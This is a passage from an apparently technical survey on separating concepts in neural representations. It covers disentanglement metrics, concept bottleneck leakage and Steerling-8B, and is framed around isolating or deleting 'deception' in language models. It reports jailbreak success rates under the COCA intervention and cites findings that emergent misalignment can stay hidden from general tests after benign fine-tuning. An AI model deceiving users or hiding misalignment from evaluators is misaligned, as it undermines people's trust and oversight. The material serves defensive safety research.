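If deception, manipulation and cruelty occur together, a reserved direction trained on examples of deception may come to represent villainy in general. It could then fail to detect when a polite, well-meaning model misleads people.

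### Concept Concentration

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, tried to reduce the overlap by changing the training data. When they plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a curved boundary separated disguised harmful requests from harmless ones, so an edit along a straight line would miss some of the harm or damage some harmless content. Their method, Concept Concentration (COCA), rewrites the training answers so that the model names the concepts in a request and checks whether any is unsafe before responding. They hope this will gather harmfulness into a part of the activations that linear methods can edit. A version of the work appeared at ICML 2026 as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*.

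The training data contained 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful instructions. Both training methods, ReFT and LoFiT, learn edits to a model's activations. The table gives the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B, ReFT | Llama 3.1 8B, LoFiT | Qwen 2.5 7B, ReFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
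| Original | 44.3% | 44.9% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Rewritten by COCA | 22.4% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 16.9% |
| Another safety-reasoning method | – | 17.1% | – | 18.6% |

The improvement did little harm to performance elsewhere. With LoFiT, Llama's average on mathematics and coding tests rose from 43.6 to 44.3, and Qwen refused 21.2% of safe prompts, down from 32.8%. Replacing the concepts with one generic label made every kind of jailbreak more successful, so naming specific concepts evidently matters.

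The evidence that straighter boundaries explain the gains is weaker. In the last row of the table, another way of training models to reason about safety achieved most of the same improvement, especially on Qwen. The direct evidence for a change in geometry is a two-dimensional plot in which harmful and harmless prompts look better separated after COCA. A stronger test would measure how well a nonlinear classifier could still detect harmfulness after a linear edit.

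Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem that can't be right as stated. According to the theorem, outside the linear case, perfectly erasing a concept requires erasing everything else. But if the activations are two independent numbers, one for harmfulness and one for language, replacing the first with its average erases harmfulness completely and leaves language untouched.

Perfect statistical erasure of a concept must also remove whatever part of other concepts is correlated with it. If colour (*c*) and size (*s*) have a correlation of 0.8, erasing every trace of colour leaves only *s* − 0.8*c*, which has 36% of the original variance in size. A developer who insisted that nothing in the activations predict harmfulness would similarly lose information about every legitimate topic that harmful requests often mention.

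### Artefact or real dependence

The overlap between safety concepts may be an artefact of the data that better training could remove. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of their persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If models learned from such stories that deception goes with cruelty, training on different stories might keep the two apart. The search doesn't establish this, because it shows only which documents are associated with the features, not how a model trained on other documents would turn out.

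Changes to fine-tuning alone have had mixed success. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of benign data can reverse the misalignment. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work in which benign fine-tuning only hid the misalignment from general tests, and it still appeared on prompts that resembled the harmful training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. Even if the association is an artefact, ordinary fine-tuning does not easily undo it.

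The overlap may instead reflect a real dependence between the concepts, which no method should erase. Naowarat and colleagues note that concepts cannot be cleanly separated when they are fundamentally entangled. The leftover similarity between related languages looks like a mild case of this, since a model that treated Spanish and Portuguese as unrelated would be worse at both.

Causal separability helps to decide whether the overlap between two concepts can be removed. The overlap is removable in principle if people can write sensible examples of every combination of the two concepts. If some combination makes no sense, part of the overlap is in the concepts' meanings.

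In dual-use biology, a developer can separate malicious intent from the topic more easily than harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. Requests about biology and requests about other topics can each be malicious or benign, so a model that treats questions about viruses as suspicious has learned a correlation between topic and intent. Benign biology questions and malicious questions on other topics should help to correct it. But the same understanding of how a virus enters cells is useful for designing a vaccine and possibly for making the virus more dangerous. Reserving a place in the model for hazardous biology can isolate specialised material with few legitimate uses, but a developer who removes the shared foundations also loses the benign uses.

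Deliberate deception requires a model of a false belief, because the speaker is trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. A teacher who works out why a pupil has misunderstood fractions also models a false belief, but without deceiving anyone. Of the four possible combinations of the two concepts, deception without a model of a false belief is missing, so the concepts are not fully separable. *Knowingly Wrong* provides related evidence that training models to give answers that contradict their own beliefs can induce misalignment, but this doesn't show whether the models confuse deceiving people with understanding people's mistakes.

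A developer can still separate the intention to mislead from the modelling of false beliefs. Suppose that, out of 100 passages, 10 are deceptive, 20 honestly describe someone's false belief, and 70 involve no false belief. All the deceptive passages require modelling a false belief, but only 20 of the 90 honest ones do. The average difference between deceptive and honest passages therefore contains 0.78 units of belief modelling for every unit of deception. Deleting that direction would damage the model's ability to model false beliefs, which teaching also requires. Comparing the 10 deceptive passages only with the 20 honest ones about false beliefs removes the belief-modelling component, for the same reason that conditional independence works on the discs. The developer could then delete the intention to mislead and leave the model able to notice and correct a user's mistake.

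## How separation is measured, and why the measures disagree

A developer who tries to separate the concept of deceiving people from the concept of understanding their mistakes needs a way to check whether the separation worked. Disentanglement research has about a dozen scores for this, and they often disagree, partly because some reward modularity (each dimension captures at most one factor) and others reward compactness (only one dimension captures each factor). All the scores below compare a code with the true factors, so they need labels.

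### Scores that hold a factor fixed

Three of the scores require control over the factors, as when a program draws each image to order.

To compute the BetaVAE score, researchers pick a factor and draw pairs of images that share its value but vary in everything else. They take the absolute difference between the two images' codes and average it over, say, 64 pairs. The average should be smallest in the dimensions that hold the shared factor. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor the pairs shared, and its accuracy is the score.

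The FactorVAE score uses a batch of images that share one factor's value. The researcher divides each dimension's variance within the batch by its variance over the whole data set, and records only which dimension has the smallest ratio. A majority vote over many batches links each dimension to a factor, and the score is how often this link gives the correct factor.

The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) measures how far a dimension moves when its own factor stays fixed and the others change:

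IRS = 1 − (largest shift with the factor fixed, averaged over its values) / (largest shift with nothing fixed).

In the mixed disc code, (*c* + 0.6*s*, 0.8*s*), changing the size at a fixed colour moves the first number by up to 0.6, out of a full range of 1.6. The first number's IRS for colour is therefore 1 − 0.6/1.6, or about 0.63. The second number has a perfect IRS of 1 for size.

### Scores built from a table of factors and dimensions

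The other scores work on any labelled data. Each begins with a table of how strongly every dimension relates to every factor and reduces the table to a single number.

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) fills the table with mutual information. For each factor, it takes the gap between the two most informative dimensions and divides by the factor's entropy *H*, the amount of information needed to specify the factor:

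MIG = average over factors of (*I*_largest − *I*_second) / *H*.

SAP, short for Separated Attribute Predictability, takes the same kind of gap in how well each dimension predicts the factor on its own.

The Modularity score also uses mutual information but compares factors within a dimension. With *K* factors, a dimension scores

1 − (sum of *I*² over all factors except the largest) / ((*K* − 1) × *I*_largest²),

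and the final score is the average over dimensions.

The DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) come from predictors that use the whole code. The researcher trains one for each factor and extracts *R*ᵢⱼ, the importance of dimension *i* for predicting factor *j*, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. Dividing *R*ᵢⱼ by dimension *i*'s total importance gives *P*ᵢⱼ, the share of that dimension's importance that belongs to factor *j*. For *K* factors and *L* dimensions,

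*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log_K *P*ᵢⱼ and *C*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *R*ᵢⱼ log_L *R*ᵢⱼ.

*D*ᵢ is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Disentanglement is the average of *D*ᵢ, weighted by each dimension's total importance. Completeness is the plain average of *C*ⱼ, and informativeness is 1 minus the prediction error.

Locatello and colleagues sort the scores by what they are meant to reward:

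| What the score rewards | Scores |
|---|---|
| One factor per dimension (modularity) | BetaVAE, FactorVAE, IRS, Modularity, DCI disentanglement |
| One dimension per factor (compactness) | MIG, SAP, DCI completeness |
| Accurate prediction from the whole code | DCI informativeness |

### An example with two one-bit factors

Suppose factors *A* and *B* are independent coin flips, so each has an entropy of one bit. A three-dimensional code holds 0.5 bit about *A* in each of its first two dimensions and 0.9 bit about *B* in the third.

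The gap for *A* is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the gap for *B* is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so MIG is 0.45. But no dimension holds information about more than one factor, so DCI disentanglement is 1 if we measure importance by mutual information. Completeness is 1 for *B* and 1 − log₃ 2 = 0.37 for *A*, so the average is 0.68.

A code could have one dimension with four values, one for each combination of *A* and *B*, and leave the other two dimensions empty.

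| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* in two dimensions, *B* in a third | 0.45 | 1 | 0.68 |
| *A* and *B* together in one dimension | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either score could mislead someone who wants to delete *A*. The first code has perfect disentanglement, but zeroing one of the two dimensions that hold *A* leaves half a bit of information about *A* in the other. The second code has a perfect MIG, but zeroing the dimension that holds *A* also deletes *B*.

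The table of pairwise information also doesn't show whether the two dimensions that encode *A* carry the same information. If the second repeats the first, the pair holds 0.5 bit about *A*, and deleting either one removes no information. If each dimension reveals *A* in the cases where the other is blank, the pair holds the full bit. MIG is 0.45 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a test on several dimensions together.

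### Disagreement in trained models

Two of the 14,000 models that Locatello and colleagues trained illustrate the problem. Both learned from simple three-dimensional scenes, and they looked about equally well separated.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

MIG gives the first model twice the score of the second, but DCI disentanglement ranks the second higher. On visual inspection, the second was arguably better, because one dimension of the first slightly changed the object's shape when it should not have.

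Such reversals were exceptions. Most of the scores agreed well on the images of flat shapes but only mildly on the other data sets. Modularity agreed least with the other scores, and IRS also agreed poorly with them.

The measures also disagree because they fill in the table in different ways. In the mixed disc code, the first number, *c* + 0.6*s*, carries information about both colour and size, while the second carries information about size alone, so the first number counts as mixed under a score based on mutual information. A linear predictor calculates colour as the first number minus three quarters of the second, and size from the second alone. Because this predictor uses the second number for both factors, the second number counts as mixed under a DCI score based on it.

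Locatello and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in real models. For one model, object colour and object size appeared to be the most entangled factors in a table based on decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour did in a table based on mutual information. Applying the same formula to different tables often changed the ranking of the models. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula with either of these two tables, and ideally with both. The scores were fairly stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less so with 100, which matters if each label requires a careful judgement about deception.

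### Tests on codes with known answers

In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) constructed codes directly from known factors to avoid uncertainty about what a trained model has learned. This also let them make a code worse in one respect at a time.

One test gradually blended neighbouring factors until every dimension was half one factor and half another. The BetaVAE score stayed perfect because each factor could still be identified by a distinctive pair of dimensions with small differences. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports a similar failure on a rotated code, which scored 0.96 on BetaVAE but only 0.34 on FactorVAE, 0.17 on MIG and 0.40 on DCI disentanglement. A high BetaVAE score is therefore weak evidence of modularity, the property it is meant to reward.

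MIG was 0 whether a code stored each factor twice or four times, because it compares only the two dimensions most informative about each factor. DCI completeness fell from 0.7 with two copies to 0.4 with four when computed with a random forest (a set of decision trees). It stayed at a perfect 1.0 when computed with lasso, a linear method that favours using few inputs, because lasso used only one copy. A sparse probe for deception could likewise find one copy without revealing the others.

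With lasso, DCI also gave pure noise a score above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that DCI with a random forest is the best all-round choice, although it is slow and needs careful tuning. They advise measuring each property and each factor separately, because a model that does fairly well on every factor can have the same average as one that fails completely on one factor. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) had already concluded that existing scores could reward entangled codes and penalise disentangled ones.

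They also argue that modularity matters more in practice than compactness. An angle, for example, is easier to use when two dimensions store its sine and cosine, because a single number would jump from 360 degrees back to 0. Putting modularity first is reasonable for deletion too. The place reserved for a concept can have several dimensions, as long as the developer knows which they are and nothing about the concept lies outside them.

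Their tests on unmeasured factors are directly relevant to language models, because nobody can list everything that varies in text. They scored a perfect code with eight factors while pretending to know only some of them. Modularity and IRS fell even though the code had not changed, while most of the other scores stayed at their maximum. A maximum score is correct for a perfect code, but it also means that those scores can't detect a dimension that mixes a measured factor with an unmeasured one.

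### How easily a predictor can use the information

Linear probes are the usual test in language models, and Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, help to explain what they establish. They add two quantities to the DCI scores. Size is the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions. Explicitness measures how simple a predictor can be and still extract the information. To compute it, they train predictors of increasing capacity and plot the error of each:

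*E* = 1 − (area between the error curve and its lowest point) / (½ × range of capacities × possible fall in error).

*E* is 1 when the simplest predictor does as well as any other, and 0 when the error falls linearly as the predictor's capacity grows.

In one experiment, a code mixed the true factors of a set of robot-arm photographs almost evenly across all its dimensions. With neural-network predictors, informativeness and explicitness were both 1.0, but disentanglement was 0.13 and completeness 0.22. A linear probe can undo a linear mixture, so it can recover every factor perfectly even when no dimension of the code corresponds to a single factor.

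Eastwood and colleagues connect these scores to identifiability. If informativeness and explicitness are both perfect, and linear predictors count as the simplest kind, the code matches the true factors up to an invertible linear transformation, which can still mix the factors. Next-token prediction leaves the same ambiguity at a language model's last layer. Ruling out mixing also requires perfect disentanglement and completeness, and a measure of importance that is zero only for dimensions the predictor doesn't use. So a team that reports near-perfect linear probes for deception has measured informativeness and explicitness but has not yet tested separation.

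High probe accuracy is also easier to get from a large representation. Explicitness rose from 0.71 for an autoencoder with seven dimensions to 0.93 for one with 500. Language models have thousands of dimensions.

The choice of predictor mattered here too. With a random forest, the raw pixels of the photographs scored 0.84 for disentanglement, more than twice the β-VAE's 0.39. With a neural network, the pixels scored 0.22 and the β-VAE 0.46. Someone who saw only the random forest scores might conclude that training had made the images more entangled.

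### Four measures for a concept's subspace

The coordinates of a language model's residual stream are arbitrary, so scoring them one by one makes little sense. Naowarat and colleagues instead split the activations into a concept's subspace, which may have several dimensions, and everything outside it. They then test what probes can predict from each part.

| Measure | What the probe predicts | Best result |
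|---|---|---|
| Retention | The concept, from its own subspace | As accurate as with all the activations |
| Leakage | The concept, from everything else | No better than always guessing the commonest class |
| Purity | Another concept, from the subspace | No better than always guessing the commonest class |
| Interference | Another concept, from everything else | As accurate as with all the activations |

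The first two measures show whether the subspace contains the concept, and the other two show whether the subspace is separate from a second concept. Each result has to be compared with a baseline. If 90% of passages are honest, a leakage score of 90% accuracy is the best possible result, because a probe that learned nothing could match it by always guessing "honest".

In BERT, the separation between gender and profession depended on which concept's subspace was tested. The gender subspace had only one dimension, contained almost no information about profession, and could be erased without making profession harder to predict. But the profession subspace did contain information about gender, and erasing the version found with the erasure method LEACE made gender harder to predict. A team that checks whether its deception direction contains information about fiction should therefore also check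 whether its fiction direction contains information about deception.

Naowarat and colleagues also applied the measures to HuBERT, a speech model, and found that containment can fail on new data. LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can find the concept outside the subspace, but only on the data used to fit the subspace. When they fitted a subspace for speaker identity on 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others, a good deal of speaker information remained outside it. Fitting on 1,172 speakers helped only a little. Enlarging the subspace to as many as 700 dimensions steadily improved containment, but it also brought more information about speech sounds into the subspace.

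The subspace for speech sounds did much better. There are only 39 classes of sound, and all of them appeared in the fitting data, whereas the number of possible speakers is unlimited. Deception is probably more like speaker identity in this respect. A subspace fitted to lies about facts might not capture misleading omissions, or forms of deception that the labellers never thought of.

### Changing a city's continent but not its language

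All four of these measures depend on what a probe can read. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for language models, instead tests what the model does after an edit. Its data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type.

Suppose researchers use a method to find where a model stores a city's continent. To test the result, they run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the activations at that location. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and insert the recorded values. If the method found the right location, the model should answer Asia. They make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain French. Because the inserted values come from a real sentence, the edit keeps the activations closer to their normal range than an arbitrary change would.

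They summarise the results in three numbers:

- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute where the answer changes to the second entity's value.
- Iso is the share of questions about other attributes where the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

The table gives the Disentangle scores, in per cent, of several methods on Llama 2 7B.

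| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace trained to change the target and spare the rest | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look because an edit that did nothing would score about 50. It would leave every other attribute correct (Iso of 1) but almost never change the target (Cause near 0). The sparse autoencoder scored slightly lower even though its edits changed some answers, which is why Cause and Iso should be reported separately. Editing more dimensions generally raised Cause but lowered Iso.

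Training explicitly to leave other attributes unchanged helped, which supports the case for penalizing unwanted side effects in the training objective. But no supervised method could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Country and language may be hard to separate because a city's country largely determines its language. That explanation works less well for latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues describe as among the least correlated attributes.

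### Features that pass the reading tests but not the steering test

RAVEL did not compare its results with the classic scores. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using a grammar that generated about 383,000 English sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers could set how strongly any two concepts were correlated. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

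The features scored high on the DCI measures of disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness. Completeness was low because each concept was scattered over many features, and probes usually needed at least ten features before adding more made little difference. The high disentanglement scores suggested that most features responded to a single concept, so steering with a feature should affect only that concept.

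To test this, the researchers picked the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept value, such as positive sentiment or past tense. They set it to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the last layer to measure what changed. They defined two ratios:

- Selectivity is the feature's effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the others.
- Independence is that same effect divided by the sum of the effects that other concepts' features have on this concept.

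Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve reported settings, and average independence was between 0.21 and 0.42. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended one. Some individual features did far better, with selectivity around 1 or higher, but most did badly, which the DCI scores did not predict. Strong correlations in the autoencoders' training data made little difference to this result.

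When Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (*R*² between 0.93 and 1.00). They conclude that the features act on separate subspaces, although each still affects several concepts. Additivity is weaker evidence for separate subspaces than they suggest, because if a later readout is roughly linear, the effects of any two edits add up even when their directions overlap. In the mixed disc code, for example, the colour and size directions have a cosine of 0.6, but pushing along both still changes a linear readout by the sum of the two separate changes.

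The steering result is also limited, because the sentences were simple and the researchers measured the effects with probes rather than in generated text. In ordinary sentences, each probe did no better than chance on concepts other than its own, so the apparent side effects don't simply reflect overlap between the probes. But setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may push the activations outside the range the probes were trained on, which could account for some of those effects.

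### Why reading a concept does not establish control over it

The clean disc code, (*c*, *s*), gets perfect scores on MIG and all three DCI measures. Suppose a later layer estimates a disc's size as *s* + 0.5*c*, perhaps because red discs were usually large in its training data. Raising the colour in the code by 0.4 then raises the estimated size by 0.2. Scores computed only from the code and the labels can't detect this, because computing them doesn't involve running the later layer.

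Conversely, the mixed code scores below 0.5 for DCI disentanglement with a linear predictor, but editing along its colour direction does no harm if the later layer computes size from the second number alone.

Low correlation between two concepts' activations is equally inconclusive. A balanced set of passages could make the activations for deception and fiction uncorrelated even if a later layer combined them whenever the model predicted a word.

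Reading tests can still show that a separation has failed. If a probe detects deception after someone has erased the reserved direction, the erasure was incomplete, and checking this takes little effort. But if a reading test finds no deception, that only justifies testing the model's behaviour next.

### What a test of a separated safety concept should report

A team that reserves a direction in a model for deception should fit its probes on some kinds of deception and test them on others. For example, it could fit them on false statements and test them on misleading omissions. It should report retention and leakage for each kind, along with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The leakage tests should include nonlinear probes and should rescale the part of the representation outside the reserved direction, to catch faint traces of deception there.

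The behavioural test could follow RAVEL. The team would take the activation along the reserved direction from an honest passage, insert it while the model is producing a deceptive one, and have people or another model judge the resulting text. The report should give the change in deception and the change in everything else separately. It should compare both with the results of an edit that does nothing, one that replaces the whole activation vector, and one of the same size in a random direction.

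The choice of what else to measure probably matters most. Serious damage to an ability closely related to deception would be hidden in an average over a hundred unrelated ones. The team should therefore list results individually for the abilities closest to deception, including writing fiction, bluffing in games, keeping a confidence and explaining someone's mistaken belief. It should also edit each of these and check that deception doesn't change. If the goal is to delete deception, the team should also report how much fine-tuning it takes to bring it back.

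Repeating the measurements with different test passages and labellers would show how much the numbers depend on each. Even a thorough report would cover only the concepts someone thought to test, so it could not rule out damage to other concepts.

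## Passing predictions through named concepts, and what leaks around them

A concept bottleneck model has a layer with one unit for each concept on a list, assigned before training starts, and it computes its answer from that layer alone. People can read a concept from its unit, or edit the unit and see how the answer changes. The design fails to the extent that information leaks, which happens when a unit carries information about something other than its own concept, or when a concept affects the answer through an unnamed channel.

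### The original design

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. The first, *g*, turns an image into concept scores, and the second, *f*, turns the scores into a prediction. One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify the species in 11,788 bird photographs through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

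- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to the true concept values.
- Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the prediction error plus *λ* times the concept error.

The jointly trained bottleneck model was about as accurate as a standard network. Its error on the X-rays was slightly smaller (0.418 against 0.441), and it misidentified 19.9% of the bird photographs, against 17.5% for the standard network. Independent training did worse on the birds, at 24.0%. The concepts were also easier to read from the bottleneck models, which got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes on the finished standard network got 9% wrong.

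A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct the bone spur score and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially. They also noted that nobody can edit a concept in isolation if the model has a side channel, a second route from the image to the answer.

### How an accurate score can leak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained X-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck. Such a model should predict the grade about as well as the concept's true value does. The jointly trained models did far better, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50 whichever concept they used, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true values. A single score worked nearly as well as all ten together, which gave an error of 0.42, so it must have carried much information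 about the grade beyond its own concept. Independent and sequential training gave errors much closer to those of the true values.

Separate training doesn't prevent leakage, however. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a model tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only its scores for "is a four" and "is a five". The dataset contained no fours or fives, so the true answer to both was always no, and the model should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time, although they had trained *g* without reference to the odd–even task. A score reflects confidence, which depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between, say, fours and other digits. Different digits tend to lie at different distances, so the score contains some information about which digit it is.

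To see how much an accurate score can leak, suppose a bottleneck contains only the concept "red", and the task is to say whether a disc is large. Large red, small red, large non-red and small non-red discs are equally common. Colour is easier to judge on a large disc, so *g* is more confident about large discs.

| Disc | Score for "red" | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large red | 0.9 | 0.4 |
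| Small red | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Small blue | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Large blue | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The score, rounded to 0 or 1, always gives the right colour. Colour is unrelated to size here, so a predictor that used the rounded score would predict size correctly half the time. But a predictor that answers "large" whenever the raw score is more than 0.3 from 0.5 is always right.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the raw score *ĉ* adds about the answer *y* once the rounded concept *c* is known:

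*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*).

In the example, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the score leaks 1 bit, which is all the information about size. If large discs received the more confident score only 80% of the time and small discs 20% of the time, the leak would be 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and the predictor would be right 80% of the time.

The leak also makes it unreliable to edit the scores. An operator who sees a score of 0.7 for "red" on a small disc that is plainly red might correct it to 1. The prediction would then change from "small" to "large", although the operator only meant to confirm the colour.

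*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower a model's performance. It proposes a test that trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second predicts the answer better, the predicted concepts are leaking information.

### Attempts to stop the leak

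The simplest remedy is to round the scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Raw scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding reduced it to about 50%, where it should have been. Rounding works less well when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture more about the images than one might expect.

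They also tried adding a spare unit to capture whatever the labels left out. Their data had three independent concepts, and the model had to predict whether at least two were present. With labels for only two concepts and no spare unit, the model still made almost perfect predictions, because the two labelled scores also carried information about the third concept. Adding a spare unit did not solve the problem, because the unit did not capture the missing concept consistently from run to run and sometimes held information about the labelled ones.

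Decorrelating the concepts did not stop the leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a model that forces its concept dimensions to be uncorrelated, and they could still predict each of three digits from any of the dimensions. Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. The "red" score, for example, depends on size even though it averages 0.5 for both large and small discs.

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) uses disentanglement to define a trustworthy score. Under this definition, concept units are aligned with the true factors if each unit depends on only one factor and rises or falls steadily with it. The "red" score is not aligned, because it still changes with size when colour is fixed. Several units may represent the same factor, so alignment requires modularity but not compactness.

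A GlanceNet is a VAE with two groups of latent variables. Labels on some of the examples tie the first group to named concepts, and the model uses only this group to make its prediction. The second group holds whatever else the decoder needs to reconstruct the image.

Marconato and colleagues attribute leakage to using a model on data unlike its training data. Suppose a model learns "four" and "five" from images of those two digits and is then given other digits. Its scores will still vary with the new digits, because they share features with fours and fives. More labels for fours and fives don't help, since a score that captures those features better also carries more information about other digits. Their GlanceNets therefore reject an input if its code is far from those of all the known classes or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. In their illustration, a three fails the first check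 and an eight fails the second. The researchers report better alignment than earlier concept models at similar accuracy.

A digit classifier can reasonably refuse unfamiliar inputs, but people value language models largely because they cope with new text. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) adds that GlanceNets recover the factors that generated the data, which may differ from the concepts their users have in mind. GlanceNets are also insufficient when the true concepts are entangled, as deception is entangled with modelling false beliefs.

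### Steerling-8B's three channels

Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues trained at Guide Labs, applies the bottleneck to text with more than 33,000 named concepts. It is a masked diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. At each position, the module divides the activation vector *h* into three parts:

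*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*.

The known part, *k*, is a sum of learned vectors, one for each named concept, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part, *u*, is a similar sum over about 100,000 concepts that have no names or labels. The residual, *ε*, is whatever is left. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each possible next token *y* divides in the same way:

score of *y* = *k*·*W*ᵧ + *u*·*W*ᵧ + *ε*·*W*ᵧ,

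where *W*ᵧ is the token's output vector. If a concept has an activation of 0.5 and its vector has a dot product of 4 with *W*ᵧ, it contributes exactly 2 to the score.

This exactness is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Since the residual is simply the remainder, the three parts would add up to *h* even if the concept vectors were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition would be practically empty if the residual did most of the work. The losses therefore have to make the concepts meaningful. The main loss rewards correct predictions of hidden tokens, and three others shape the concept module:

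- The concept loss compares activations with labels. An automatic annotator labelled short chunks of text, not single tokens, so the loss uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in a chunk. With activations of 0.5 and 0.2 at two hidden tokens, that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to equal *h* minus the known part that the correct labels would give.
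- The independence loss penalises the squared covariances between the known and unknown parts.

Two further measures work against leakage and overuse of the residual. During part of training, the procedure replaces predicted concepts with the labelled ones, an idea taken from independent training. It also drops the residual at random so that the model can't rely on it. Madsen and colleagues wanted to remove the residual altogether, but found that doing so lost too much capability.

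Worryingly, the reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to store information about deception when the labels miss it. If the annotator overlooks a deceptive passage, the labelled part contains no deception, so anything *h* holds about deception becomes part of what the unnamed concepts are trained to reconstruct.

### Are the concepts disentangled by construction?

The module still has superposition, although Madsen and colleagues write that it "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own learned vector. People don't have to search for the vectors, but many of the vectors must overlap, because there are about eight times as many concepts as dimensions. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a clinical test of the model, reports 33,732 named concepts in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

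The unavoidable overlap between that many vectors is small. The root-mean-square cosine between pairs must be at least about 0.015, roughly what random directions would give. But no loss pushes the named vectors towards this minimum, and related concepts such as fraud and deception probably overlap much more. To save parameters, Madsen and colleagues build all the unnamed vectors from 256 shared vectors, which raises their minimum to about 0.06.

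Suppressing a concept by subtracting its vector also affected unrelated words that overlapped with the vector. For example, subtracting the vector for academic and commercial publishing made tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the vector happened to point away from them. The fix was to subtract the concept's contribution only from tokens that it promotes.

The independence loss compares the known part as a whole with the unknown part as a whole, so it doesn't address overlap between named concepts. Deception and fiction could have nearly the same direction without raising the loss. The loss also measures only linear dependence. Madsen and colleagues defend this choice because the output layer is linear, so if the covariances are zero, the known and unknown contributions to any token's score are uncorrelated. They consider this the property that attribution requires.

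Uncorrelated contributions can still leak because the model converts scores into probabilities nonlinearly. Let *r* be the "red" score from the disc example, which has no correlation with size. Suppose the output layer gives the word "huge" a score of 20(*r* − 0.5), "big" a score of −20(*r* − 0.5), and "small" a constant 6. The scores are then 8, −8 and 6 for a large red disc (*r* = 0.9), and 4, −4 and 6 for a small red disc (*r* = 0.7). For each of the four discs, the model would choose a word of the right size with a probability of 88%. If the unknown part encoded deception in this way, the independence loss could be zero, and deleting the named concept would leave the deception in place.

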